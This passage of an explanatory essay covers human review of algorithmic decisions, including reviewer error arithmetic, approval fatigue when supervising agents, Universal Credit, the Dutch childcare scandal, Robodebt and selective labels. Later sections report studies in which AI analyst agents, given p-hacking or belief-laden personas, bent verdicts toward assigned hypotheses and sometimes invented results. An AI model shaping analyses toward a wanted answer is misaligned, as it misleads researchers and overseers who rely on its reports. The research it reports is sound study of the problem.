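A reviewer who stays alert can still increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose software recommends a decision on each of 1,000 claims and is wrong on 20 of them, or 2%. The reviewer corrects 70% of the errors, which is 14, but also overturns 5% of the 980 correct recommendations, which creates 49 new errors. There are now 55 wrong decisions instead of 20. If the software had been wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewer would have corrected 140 errors and created 40.

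In general, if *p* is the software's error rate, *h* the share of errors that a reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns, then review reduces the number of errors only when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

With *p* at 2% and *h* at 70%, she must wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.4% of the correct recommendations. This limit counts all errors equally. If wrongly refusing a family is much worse than wrongly paying one, a review that prevents wrongful refusals may be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors.

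Such figures reflect both a reviewer's ability to tell bad outputs from good ones and her readiness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate the two using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Telling staff to be more sceptical mainly makes them readier to object, so they catch more errors but also overturn more correct results. Giving them information that the software lacks, for example through a phone call with the claimant, can help them tell the difference.

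### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as code and databases. Its supervisor has far more to follow than someone reviewing a score, who judges a single number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) lists the plans, tool choices, intermediate results and requests for permission that the supervisor would need to understand, often faster than she can read them. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

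Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that supervising an agent erodes the skills needed to supervise it. This extends an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, yet must still step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of this among experienced programmers, who assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also warn that careless approvals may shape later versions of the system, because developers use human feedback to train models.

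A benefits caseworker who no longer works out entitlements herself may in time become unable to notice when an agent has miscalculated one. Mitchell and colleagues draw suggestive evidence for this from research on automation, writing and programming, some of which is not closely related to casework. For instance, they cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not establish how well those people would spot an error in someone else's work. A study that tested the same supervisors before and after a year of using agents would be more convincing.

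Under the proposed remedies, developers could make an agent pause at important points and build interfaces that help a supervisor catch up on what it has done. Organisations could rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue, and have them keep doing some of the work without the agent. These measures take time, and organisations usually buy agents to save time.

### Giving reviewers a job they can do

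Crootof, Kaminski and Price think lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what that person should do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and taking responsibility. These roles need different working conditions. Correcting errors takes expertise and information, while slowing the process down may only take the authority to pause it. Lawmakers who leave the role undefined tend to assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, though they may just as easily have the weaknesses of both.

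Human review can also give claimants a hearing, which partly answers Green, since most of Green's evidence concerns the quality of decisions. A claimant may want to explain to someone why her payslip was late, and a reviewer can listen even if reviewers as a group do not improve accuracy. It would be odd to abolish appeals because they correct few errors. But a city that keeps reviewers to give claimants a hearing should not also cite them as proof that its model is safe.

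When human review is meant to catch mistakes, the way the work is organised can help. Green reports that people working with algorithms did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. Planting errors, as the EDPS checklist recommends, can show whether reviewers then catch more. Green accepts that research may bring further improvement but doubts that it can remove the basic difficulty, which is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to judge the predictions.

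He therefore proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable, with evidence that the planned form of human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person checking every case. The agency would then publish its justification and could not start using the algorithm until the proposal had received public review and approval.

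A council can approve a report without scrutiny, just as a caseworker can approve a claim, and a slow approval process could delay a tool that is better than current practice. But the people approving a system would be in a much better position than a caseworker with a queue. They would have weeks to think, could ask what other models the agency considered, and could refuse. Their decision would also apply to every case, and they would find it harder to shift responsibility to the staff using the system. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong about 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

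### Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) defends its models by pointing to human review of individual cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026) reports that the department is testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff will make all the decisions.

The test concerns Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether an existing claim is correct. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants and reports that the scheme has grown rapidly since 2022. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that more than two million people are due for review by the end of the decade and that the department already uses automation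 to select some of them. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that staff found 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect, a smaller share than the department had expected. Claimants in the other 80% of cases still bore the burden of a review, and a caseworker who confirms that a claim is correct cannot undo the department's decision to check it.

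Official answers tend to describe only the later decision. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply would still be true if a model chose which claims to review, because a review of this kind is not a fraud investigation. Parliament cannot tell from the reply whether a model selects people fairly.

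The DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, in use since 2021, gives better evidence of what reviewers can correct. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model flagged. These rejections saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 each.

The department's fairness analysis found that the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. If a caseworker approves an advance for a 50-year-old whom the model wrongly flagged, she corrects his case, but the model will keep flagging people like him. She may not notice the pattern because she sees one file at a time. Analysts found it by comparing the model's referrals with the results of many reviews, and the department then committed to retraining the model. Reviewers'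 decisions can therefore help control a system, provided that someone collects them and has the authority to act on the findings.

The same analysis is harder to interpret for nationality. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected a similar share of the referrals in both groups. This could mean that the flags were equally accurate for both groups, or that staff deferred to the model equally for both because they knew it had flagged every request they reviewed. The department could find out by giving staff a mix of flagged and unflagged requests without telling them which were which.

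### Taking the override away

In Australia, assessors interview older people who apply for publicly funded home care, but software determines the result. Under Support at Home, a scheme that began in November 2025, the assessor records the person's answers in the government's Integrated Assessment Tool, and a fixed set of rules converts them into a classification that determines how much funding the person receives. Australian press reports after the launch said that assessors could not override the classification, so an applicant who disagreed had to seek a formal review. In December 2025 the Guardian reported similar plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, under which a computer would generate a person's support plan from an assessment and staff would have no discretion to amend it.

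An assessor in this position still has some influence, because she decides what to record. If she thinks the rules will produce too little support, she may be tempted to exaggerate the person's needs, which would make the records less reliable. Officials who set the rules have far more control, so human control of the system can be extensive even when the assessor has almost none. If they changed the weight given to a fall or to memory loss, for example, the funding of everyone with that problem would change.

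Amazon made a comparable change where no law on human review applied. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that software had taken over much of the work of the company's retail managers, who used to forecast demand, order stock and negotiate prices. Amazon called the effort "hands off the wheel". At first, managers could override the software's orders, but the company pressed them to do so less often, and many moved to other jobs. Someone still had to decide how much the software should favour profit over low prices or full shelves.

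Amazon's stock ordering is only partly comparable to benefits decisions. When Amazon orders too many umbrellas, it loses money and soon sees the unsold stock in its warehouse. A benefits agency that wrongly rejects a claim saves money, and it may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant can get a person to review her case.

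## Choosing what data to collect

When a caseworker in the hypothetical city wrongly rejects a claim, she enters the wrong decision in the records. Unless the claimant appeals, the next model is trained on that record. The model therefore depends on which cases staff examined and what they wrote down. Someone has to decide whom to collect data about, which facts to record, who supplies the labels and how long to keep the files.

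### What goes into the records

The city could train its model on claims that staff have already reviewed, or pay for reviews of a random sample of claims. The existing reviews are cheaper, but most of them concern people whom someone found suspicious. Neither set includes families who were entitled to a benefit but never applied.

Adding a feature to a model can make its predictions worse if staff recorded outcomes more thoroughly for some people than for others. This is a problem for a widely shared view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that investigators should use as much data as they have because informative features improve predictions and the software will discard uninformative ones. Suppose 10% of claims contain an error in both the north and the south of a city, but staff catch 80% of the errors in the north and only 40% in the south.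 The records will show errors in 8% of northern claims and 4% of southern ones, so a model that uses postcodes will rate northerners as twice as risky. Without postcodes, it might correctly treat the two areas alike.

The labels may come from a trainee after a ten-minute check, from an appeal tribunal or from other software. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that the documentation of a health dataset explain who decided which labels to include and how people or software produced them. The documentation should also identify labels that depended on someone's discretion. The city could do the same for the label "overpaid", so that a later team knows whose judgment it is copying.

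By deciding how long to keep files, the city partly decides what the model can learn. If it deletes review files after two years, the model cannot learn from a dispute that took three years to settle, and nobody can check whether earlier reviews singled out one group. If it keeps them for ten years, the model will learn from claims made under rules that no longer exist.

Some facts never reach the records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that simulated crime in Bogotá. The researchers generated crimes for each district, then removed those that victims would not have reported. Models trained on the remaining crimes predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, regardless of how much crime those districts had. This bias came from victims not reporting crimes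 rather than from police patrolling some places more than others.

Developers have often given data collection little attention. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked in high-stakes fields such as health and conservation. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes further problems that build up over time. Field workers often had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, with little training or reward. The study shows how such failures happen, but 53 interviews cannot establish how common they are across the industry.

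Software has since taken over some of the data work, mostly the steps after collection. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues surveyed 45 agents in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) and found that most concentrated on exploring data and building models. Most neglected the earlier step of understanding what an organisation needs, which is when someone would notice that the form has no box for irregular hours.

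### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit from the tax authority. During the 2010s, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay the entire benefit over a minor paperwork error, and many families fell deep into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

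The authority used a model to score applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores but were not told why the model had flagged them. One risk indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials had a reason to check residence permits, because a foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence. But a Canadian with a valid permit meets that condition as fully as a Dutch citizen, and her nationality does not indicate whether she paid the childminder.

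The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had not needed nationality to assess risk and that using it was discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of the dual nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in January 2014. The regulator announced a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021.

People chose to use the nationality indicator when they could have left it out, and that choice made the system worse. Some of the harm had causes other than the model. Investigators also pursued whole childcare agencies together with the parents who used them, and demanding full repayment turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

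Deleting the nationality field might not have fixed such a model. If investigators had examined foreign parents more often, the files would still contain more recorded errors for them. Other features, such as an address, could also partly stand in for nationality.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the data. Its main example is bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released him. Similarly, a city that reviews 1,000 of 20,000 benefit claims knows the outcome of only those 1,000. If a developer labels the other 19,000 "correct", the model will learn to overlook the kinds of error that staff never looked for.

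Selective labels also make a model hard to test. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. He could check whether the borrower had defaulted when the model was stricter than a loan officer, but not when it was more lenient, because the officer had made no loan.

For example, suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. A new model would approve 620, of whom the officers approved 520 and refused 100. Of the 520, 52 defaulted. If the other 100 would all have repaid, the model's default rate is 52 out of 620, or 8%. If they would all have defaulted, it is 152 out of 620, or 25%. More records of the same kind will not narrow this range, because they will also lack outcomes for the people officers refused.

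A lender can get the missing outcomes by approving some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) presents unusually good evidence from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications this way. Of these borrowers, 66% missed payments for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of those the company accepted in the normal way. A model tested only on normally accepted customers would look safer than it was. In one of the paper's simulations, such a test put the share of bad loans at about 1.4%, when the true share was about 21%.

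Such experiments are expensive for a lender, so Kozodoi and colleagues also tried estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. Adding these estimates to the training data improved the models only modestly. Using estimates to test a model worked much better, even when they were rather inaccurate. But estimates are less reliable if the original decision-maker knew something that the records omit, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. For example, a loan officer may have approved someone with a poor credit history because she brought a signed job offer to the interview. Applicants with identical records but no job offer may be much riskier.

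In the invented city, random checks would have a smaller downside. Suppose the city's model finds errors in 30% of the claims it selects, compared with 10% in a random sample. If the city used 100 of its 1,000 reviews for random claims, those 100 reviews would find about 10 errors instead of 30. The city would find about 20 fewer errors, but it would learn about claims the model doesn't select. A sample of 100 would measure the overall error rate only to within about six percentage points either way, so a city that wanted a precise figure would have to review more random claims and miss more errors. Someone also has to justify the inconvenience to the families, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

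### When the system writes its own records

If a system's decisions determine which cases staff examine, and its model then learns from what they find, the system in effect selects its own training data. Suppose districts A and B have the same true crime rate, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. Each day one patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents. The patrol finds an incident every two days on average, and the police record only what it finds, so the patrol always goes to A and B's count stays at 40.

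| Days of patrols | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 560 | 40 | 93% |

Nobody falsified anything, and each new record describes a real incident. But the patrol never visits B, so the data cannot reveal that the districts are alike. The growing record can even make the police more confident in their mistake. (Patrols may also deter crime and so alter the outcome itself, which is a separate problem.)

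Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study a less extreme rule that sends patrols to districts in proportion to their records. They represent the records as balls in an urn, red for one district and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball at random, visit the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

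If crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 60 and 40, A's eventual share averages 60% and usually falls between about 50% and 70%. Starting with 6 and 4 gives the same average but a much wider range, so a few early incidents could determine where the police go for years. The police don't learn that the true split is 50–50 in either case.

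Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the outcome more extreme. If patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the second. Crimes reported by residents reduce the distortion, because residents can report crimes in a district without patrols, but they do not remove it.

To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the records from heavily patrolled districts. In the two-district case, the police should discard an incident found in A with the same probability as a patrol going there. When the police go to A 60% of the time, they keep 40% of the incidents they find in A and 60% of those they find in B. If *r* is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the expected number of new records per day is

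A: 0.6 × *r* × 0.4 = 0.24*r*

B: 0.4 × *r* × 0.6 = 0.24*r*.

Both districts now gain records at the same rate, so A's share gradually moves towards 50%. The police can also keep every record and give less weight to those from places they visit often. Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial crime prediction program, by filtering only the data it received. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, its predictions then fluctuated around the correct split.

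The correction would not help the patrol in the table, because that patrol never goes to B and so there are no records from B to weight. The police would first have to send some patrols there. Ensign and colleagues also assume that patrols and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate, and they warn that the correction might fail otherwise. The under-reporting simulated in Bogotá would violate this assumption.

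These loops do not require machine learning. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive systems with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to areas with many past crimes. Both methods developed feedback loops, so a city that returned to the older method would not escape the problem. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some of the simulations, the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, contrary to earlier findings elsewhere.

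In the two-district case, someone chose the patrol rule and someone allowed its results back into the data. Each decision may have looked harmless, but together they ended data collection in B, and perhaps nobody ever considered whether to stop collecting data there. To make that choice deliberately, someone would have had to see the alternative, such as sending one patrol in ten to a random district.

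### Letting software choose the next case

Developers can also automate data collection on purpose. In active learning, software chooses which unlabelled cases a person should label next. The usual method starts with a small labelled set, a pool of unlabelled cases and a budget. The software trains a model on the labelled set, scores every case in the pool, and sends the highest-scoring one to a person. It then adds that person's label to the training data and repeats until the budget runs out.

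The most popular scoring rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case on which the model is least sure. One version selects

*x*\* = the case *x* with the largest value of 1 − P(*ŷ* | *x*),

where *ŷ* is the label that the model considers most likely for that case and P is the probability it assigns to that label. Suppose the city's model gives three claims a 5%, 48% and 90% chance of containing an error. The most likely label is "correct" for the first two and "error" for the third, so their uncertainty scores are 0.05, 0.48 and 0.10. The software sends the second claim to a caseworker. If the city only wanted to find an error today, it would choose the third.

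Other versions use the gap between the two most likely labels, or entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. With two possible labels, all three versions pick the same case, as *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) explains. With three labels they can disagree:

| | Correct | Overpaid | Underpaid | Top two labels closest | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim C | 50% | 49% | 1% | Selected | |
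| Claim D | 45% | 30% | 25% | | Selected |

Under the first rule, a caseworker would spend time checking whether C is an overpayment. Under the second, she would review D, which has a real chance of being an underpayment. A developer who picks a formula from a software library might not realise that it affects which families the model learns about.

Uncertainty sampling can also miss cases where the model is wrong but assigns high confidence to its prediction. If the model gives every claimant with irregular wages a 95% chance of an error, uncertainty sampling will seldom select those claims for labelling, even if most are correct. *D-CALM* (2023) describes a method that sorts the pool into groups of similar cases and then picks informative ones from each. This spreads the labels more widely, but it cannot reach people who are missing from the pool.

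A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several actions and learns only from the result of the one it takes. It has to balance using the action that seems best against trying others to learn more. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", since a gambler cannot know what the other machines would have paid. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out the connection with lending, where only an approved loan produces an outcome.

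One common rule gives each action a score of

average result so far + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the total number of trials, *n* is the number for that action, and *c* sets how much the software explores. Suppose the city has reviewed 100 claims from people with irregular wages and found 30 errors. It has reviewed only four from newly self-employed people and found one. With *c* at 0.2, the scores are 0.34 and 0.47, so the software chooses a self-employed claimant next. If the error rate in that group stayed at 25%, it would switch back after about 18 more reviews. With *c* at zero, it would continue reviewing people with irregular wages and might never learn much about the self-employed.

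This kind of rule would help in the two-district case because it compares incidents per visit instead of total records, and the bonus for B grows while the patrol stays away. But the police would then visit some places partly to gather information, and residents might object.

### Agents that select training data

AI agents can write the selection rule themselves. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a pool of 665,000 examples for training a model to answer questions about images. Each agent could select 10,000 examples, train the model on them, see its test scores and revise the selection, up to ten times. The model averaged 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. With the best agent's selections it averaged 33.7, so 1.5% of the data produced 59% of the gain. The best of ten random selections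 scored 32.5.

The agents mostly adjusted the mix of sources and rarely tried a different kind of rule, even with research papers available. They explored more when their instructions required them to adapt a published method at every step. They could do the work reliably, but people still had to tell them how to search.

Random selection is hard to improve on when people have already prepared the pool well. In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote rules for choosing about 14 million documents from a pool of 553 million that people had already filtered. Separate searches were run for two measures of success. The best rule from one search picked a third of its documents at random, and the best rule from the other picked half. On the largest model tested, the better of the two rules scored 0.273 on a set of 22 tasks, compared with 0.261 for purely random selection.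 On the other measure, how well the model predicted new text, random selection was slightly better.

Different agents also choose different data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents searched a public library for datasets to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding. On average, two runs of the same agent shared 24% of the datasets that either run selected, while runs of two different agents shared only 7%. An organisation that switches agents may therefore change its training data substantially without anyone comparing the two selections.

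Companies have begun to apply such methods to the records of running products. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube system that writes its own database queries to find patterns in users' behaviour, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built by the company Fastino Labs, that starts from mistakes that people or another language model have identified in a deployed model's answers. The agent searches the logs for similar failures, writes new training examples and retrains the model. It accepts the new version only if no more than two previously correct answers in a test set become wrong. In seven test scenarios it improved or maintained performance, while simply retraining on the logged data reduced performance by up to 43 points. The logs in these scenarios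 were synthetic, so real customers' records may be harder to work with.

The methods leave different decisions to people:

| Method | What the software chooses | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | The next case to label | The pool, the budget, the possible labels and who applies them |
| Bandit algorithm | The next action, and so the next outcome to observe | The available actions, how to score results and how much to explore |
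| Agents in the tests by Kang and colleagues | The training examples and the selection rule | The pool, the budget, the training method and the tests |
| Agents in the tests by Meng and colleagues | The selection rule | The pool, the budget, the document features and the measure of success |
| The agent that Atreja and colleagues built | Which failures to study and what examples to add | The task, access to the logs and the limit on new mistakes |

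People decide the purpose in every case, and they decide what data the organisation records. An agent can invent a claimant with irregular hours to fill a gap in the data, but the invented claimant will reflect the agent's existing assumptions about such people. The city would have to change its form or ask these people to learn what their lives are like.

### Legal limits

In Europe, the GDPR restricts both the collection and reuse of personal data. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Suppose a family gives the city bank statements to prove that its savings are below a limit. If the city later wants to search those statements for spending patterns linked to fraud, it needs the family's consent, a law that allows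 the new use, or a convincing argument that the two purposes are compatible. In making that argument, the city must consider how closely the purposes are connected and how the new use could affect the family.

Data minimisation requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. It rules out collecting everything in the hope that some of it will be useful to the software, though it sets no fixed number of features. A related principle, storage limitation, forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. These duties still apply when an agent has access to an entire database, so the city must be able to explain why the agent needs each kind of record.

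Enforcement is harder. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) note in *Personal Data as a Human Right* that investigators often need access for audits, technical expertise and sustained capacity, which many institutions struggle to maintain. In the Dutch case, the regulator issued its fine about three years after the tax authority stopped using nationality in its model.

Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance, applies to companies that build high-risk systems, including many used for credit and public benefits. They must examine where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, what they assume the data measure, and which gaps or biases could cause harm. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A lender that trained a model only on approved customers would have to consider whether those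 customers adequately represent all applicants. Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into the data. These duties have the same postponed start dates as Article 14.

Collecting less data can make discrimination harder to detect. The city may have no good reason to score claimants by ethnic origin, but without that information it cannot directly measure whether its model treats one ethnic group worse than another. The AI Act allows developers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, one of which is that other data would not be enough. The city could then give the ethnic origin data to the model's auditors and keep it out of the model's features.

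## Interpreting the data

After a city decides which records to keep, it must still decide how to interpret them. A tax record showing €26,000 for the year could belong to someone who worked all year or to someone who lost her job in June. Someone has to choose one interpretation or look for evidence of which is true. In Australia, officials chose an interpretation that led the government to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people.

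### Robodebt

Australia pays most working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a full year. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If they did not supply payslips or other evidence, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

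Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were different.) A seasonal worker earns A$26,000 in thirteen fortnights, then nothing in the next thirteen, when she claims the benefit. She is entitled to the full A$500 each time. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, which cuts her entitlement to A$50 and creates a debt of A$450 for each of the thirteen payments. Now take a man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it when he claimed in the second half:

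| | Real income per fortnight on benefit | Averaged income | Real debt | Calculated debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal worker | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Steady worker | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The annual figure is the same for both, so telling them apart requires more detailed records, such as payslips. Before Robodebt, staff sometimes averaged income too, but they usually asked employers for missing details first. Robodebt left that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier.

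A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 on who had chosen this reading. Officials at the Department of Human Services developed the proposal in 2014 to save money. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. In early 2015 the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief stating that the plan would need new legislation. The version of the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

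The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. He rejects that finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. She had told the commission that her silence was an oversight. In 2018 a law firm wrote draft advice that again found the practice unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised. The government kept using income averaging until late 2019.

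Cabinet approved Robodebt, but ministers did not decisively choose income averaging. Their papers did not mention it, so they could hardly compare it with another way of reading the tax data. The people who kept averaging in the design after lawyers had objected made that choice. The software only divided one number by another and used no machine learning.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

The seasonal worker's payslips would have settled her case, but in other analyses no document can show which reading is right. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records on about 2,000 football players in the top leagues of four European countries. They asked every team whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

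Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. Their estimates ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31.

The teams of analysts reached different results partly because they adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Suppose that defenders get more red cards than other players, and that dark-skinned players more often play in defence. A team that adjusts for position will then find less bias than one that doesn't. The adjustment makes sense if the aim is to compare players doing the same job, but it would hide part of the unfairness if coaches' prejudice helped to determine who plays in defence.

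The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called such a series of reasonable choices a "garden of forking paths". Analysts can reach different results without being biased. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) point out in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that the beliefs researchers reported beforehand were not strongly associated with what they found, either in the football study or in a later one in which 73 teams analysed data on immigration.

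### AI analysts on the same data

Studies with dozens of human teams take months or years to organise. Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents and ran 4,946 analyses. They used four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) and three datasets: the football records, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys that record how much television news people watch. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose a statistical method and reported whether the results supported the hypothesis.

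The instructions also gave each agent one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. A fourth told the agent to look for results that supported the hypothesis within normal research practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results. About two-thirds of the runs passed.

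Even among the analyses that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. On the television data, agents with the p-hacking persona judged the hypothesis supported 34 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible. On the programming trial, the difference was 66 points.

Those gaps are between a sceptic and an agent instructed to find support. The difference was modest between agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible and those told only that it was implausible, which matches the finding about human researchers' beliefs. The auditor also rejected more runs with the p-hacking persona (57%) than neutral runs (23%). But an organisation that wants a particular answer can write the instructions, run the agent many times and publish only an analysis that passes an audit.

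Later work suggests that the influence can enter at several stages. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. After exploring alternative analyses, they tended to select a final one that fitted their assigned belief. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to favour results showing that immigration reduces support for social policies changed the verdicts of one agent, Claude Code, but not its estimates, so checking only the estimates would have missed the change.

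*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in medicine, elections and geopolitical forecasting in which agents without a persona received identical numbers with different descriptions of what the numbers measured. The description changed how some of the agents analyzed them. A city could run a similar test by giving an agent its figures on late income reports twice, once under the heading "fraud" and once under "paperwork errors".

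### Testing published findings automatically

Agents can also look for findings that depend on a questionable choice. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to 20 published papers based on a large American cancer registry. An agent first repeated the original work and reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims. A claim usually counted as reproduced if the agent's number was within 5% of the published one. Missing or revised data caused most of the failures, and the agent's own mistakes caused about 11%.

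For findings that the agent reproduced completely, the software listed up to 20 choices per paper, such as which patients to include or which statistical model to use. It proposed a defensible alternative to each, changed one choice at a time, and scored the effect on the paper's conclusions from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a main conclusion needed major qualification, lost its support or reversed. This happened in 55 of 579 findings, or 9.5%.

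Experts then reviewed ten of the flagged cases. In nine, they judged that the software had not shown an important change under a defensible alternative, and the tenth needed more work. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the medical papers are robust. It is also a warning that the software, though quick to generate alternatives, is much less reliable at recognising which ones a specialist would accept. The test could also miss problems, because it changed one choice at a time and so could not reveal a conclusion that fails only when two choices change together. Findings that the agent could not reproduce were never tested.

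### When an agent has a preference

Analysts increasingly work alongside an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes code and gives advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption in a randomised experiment.

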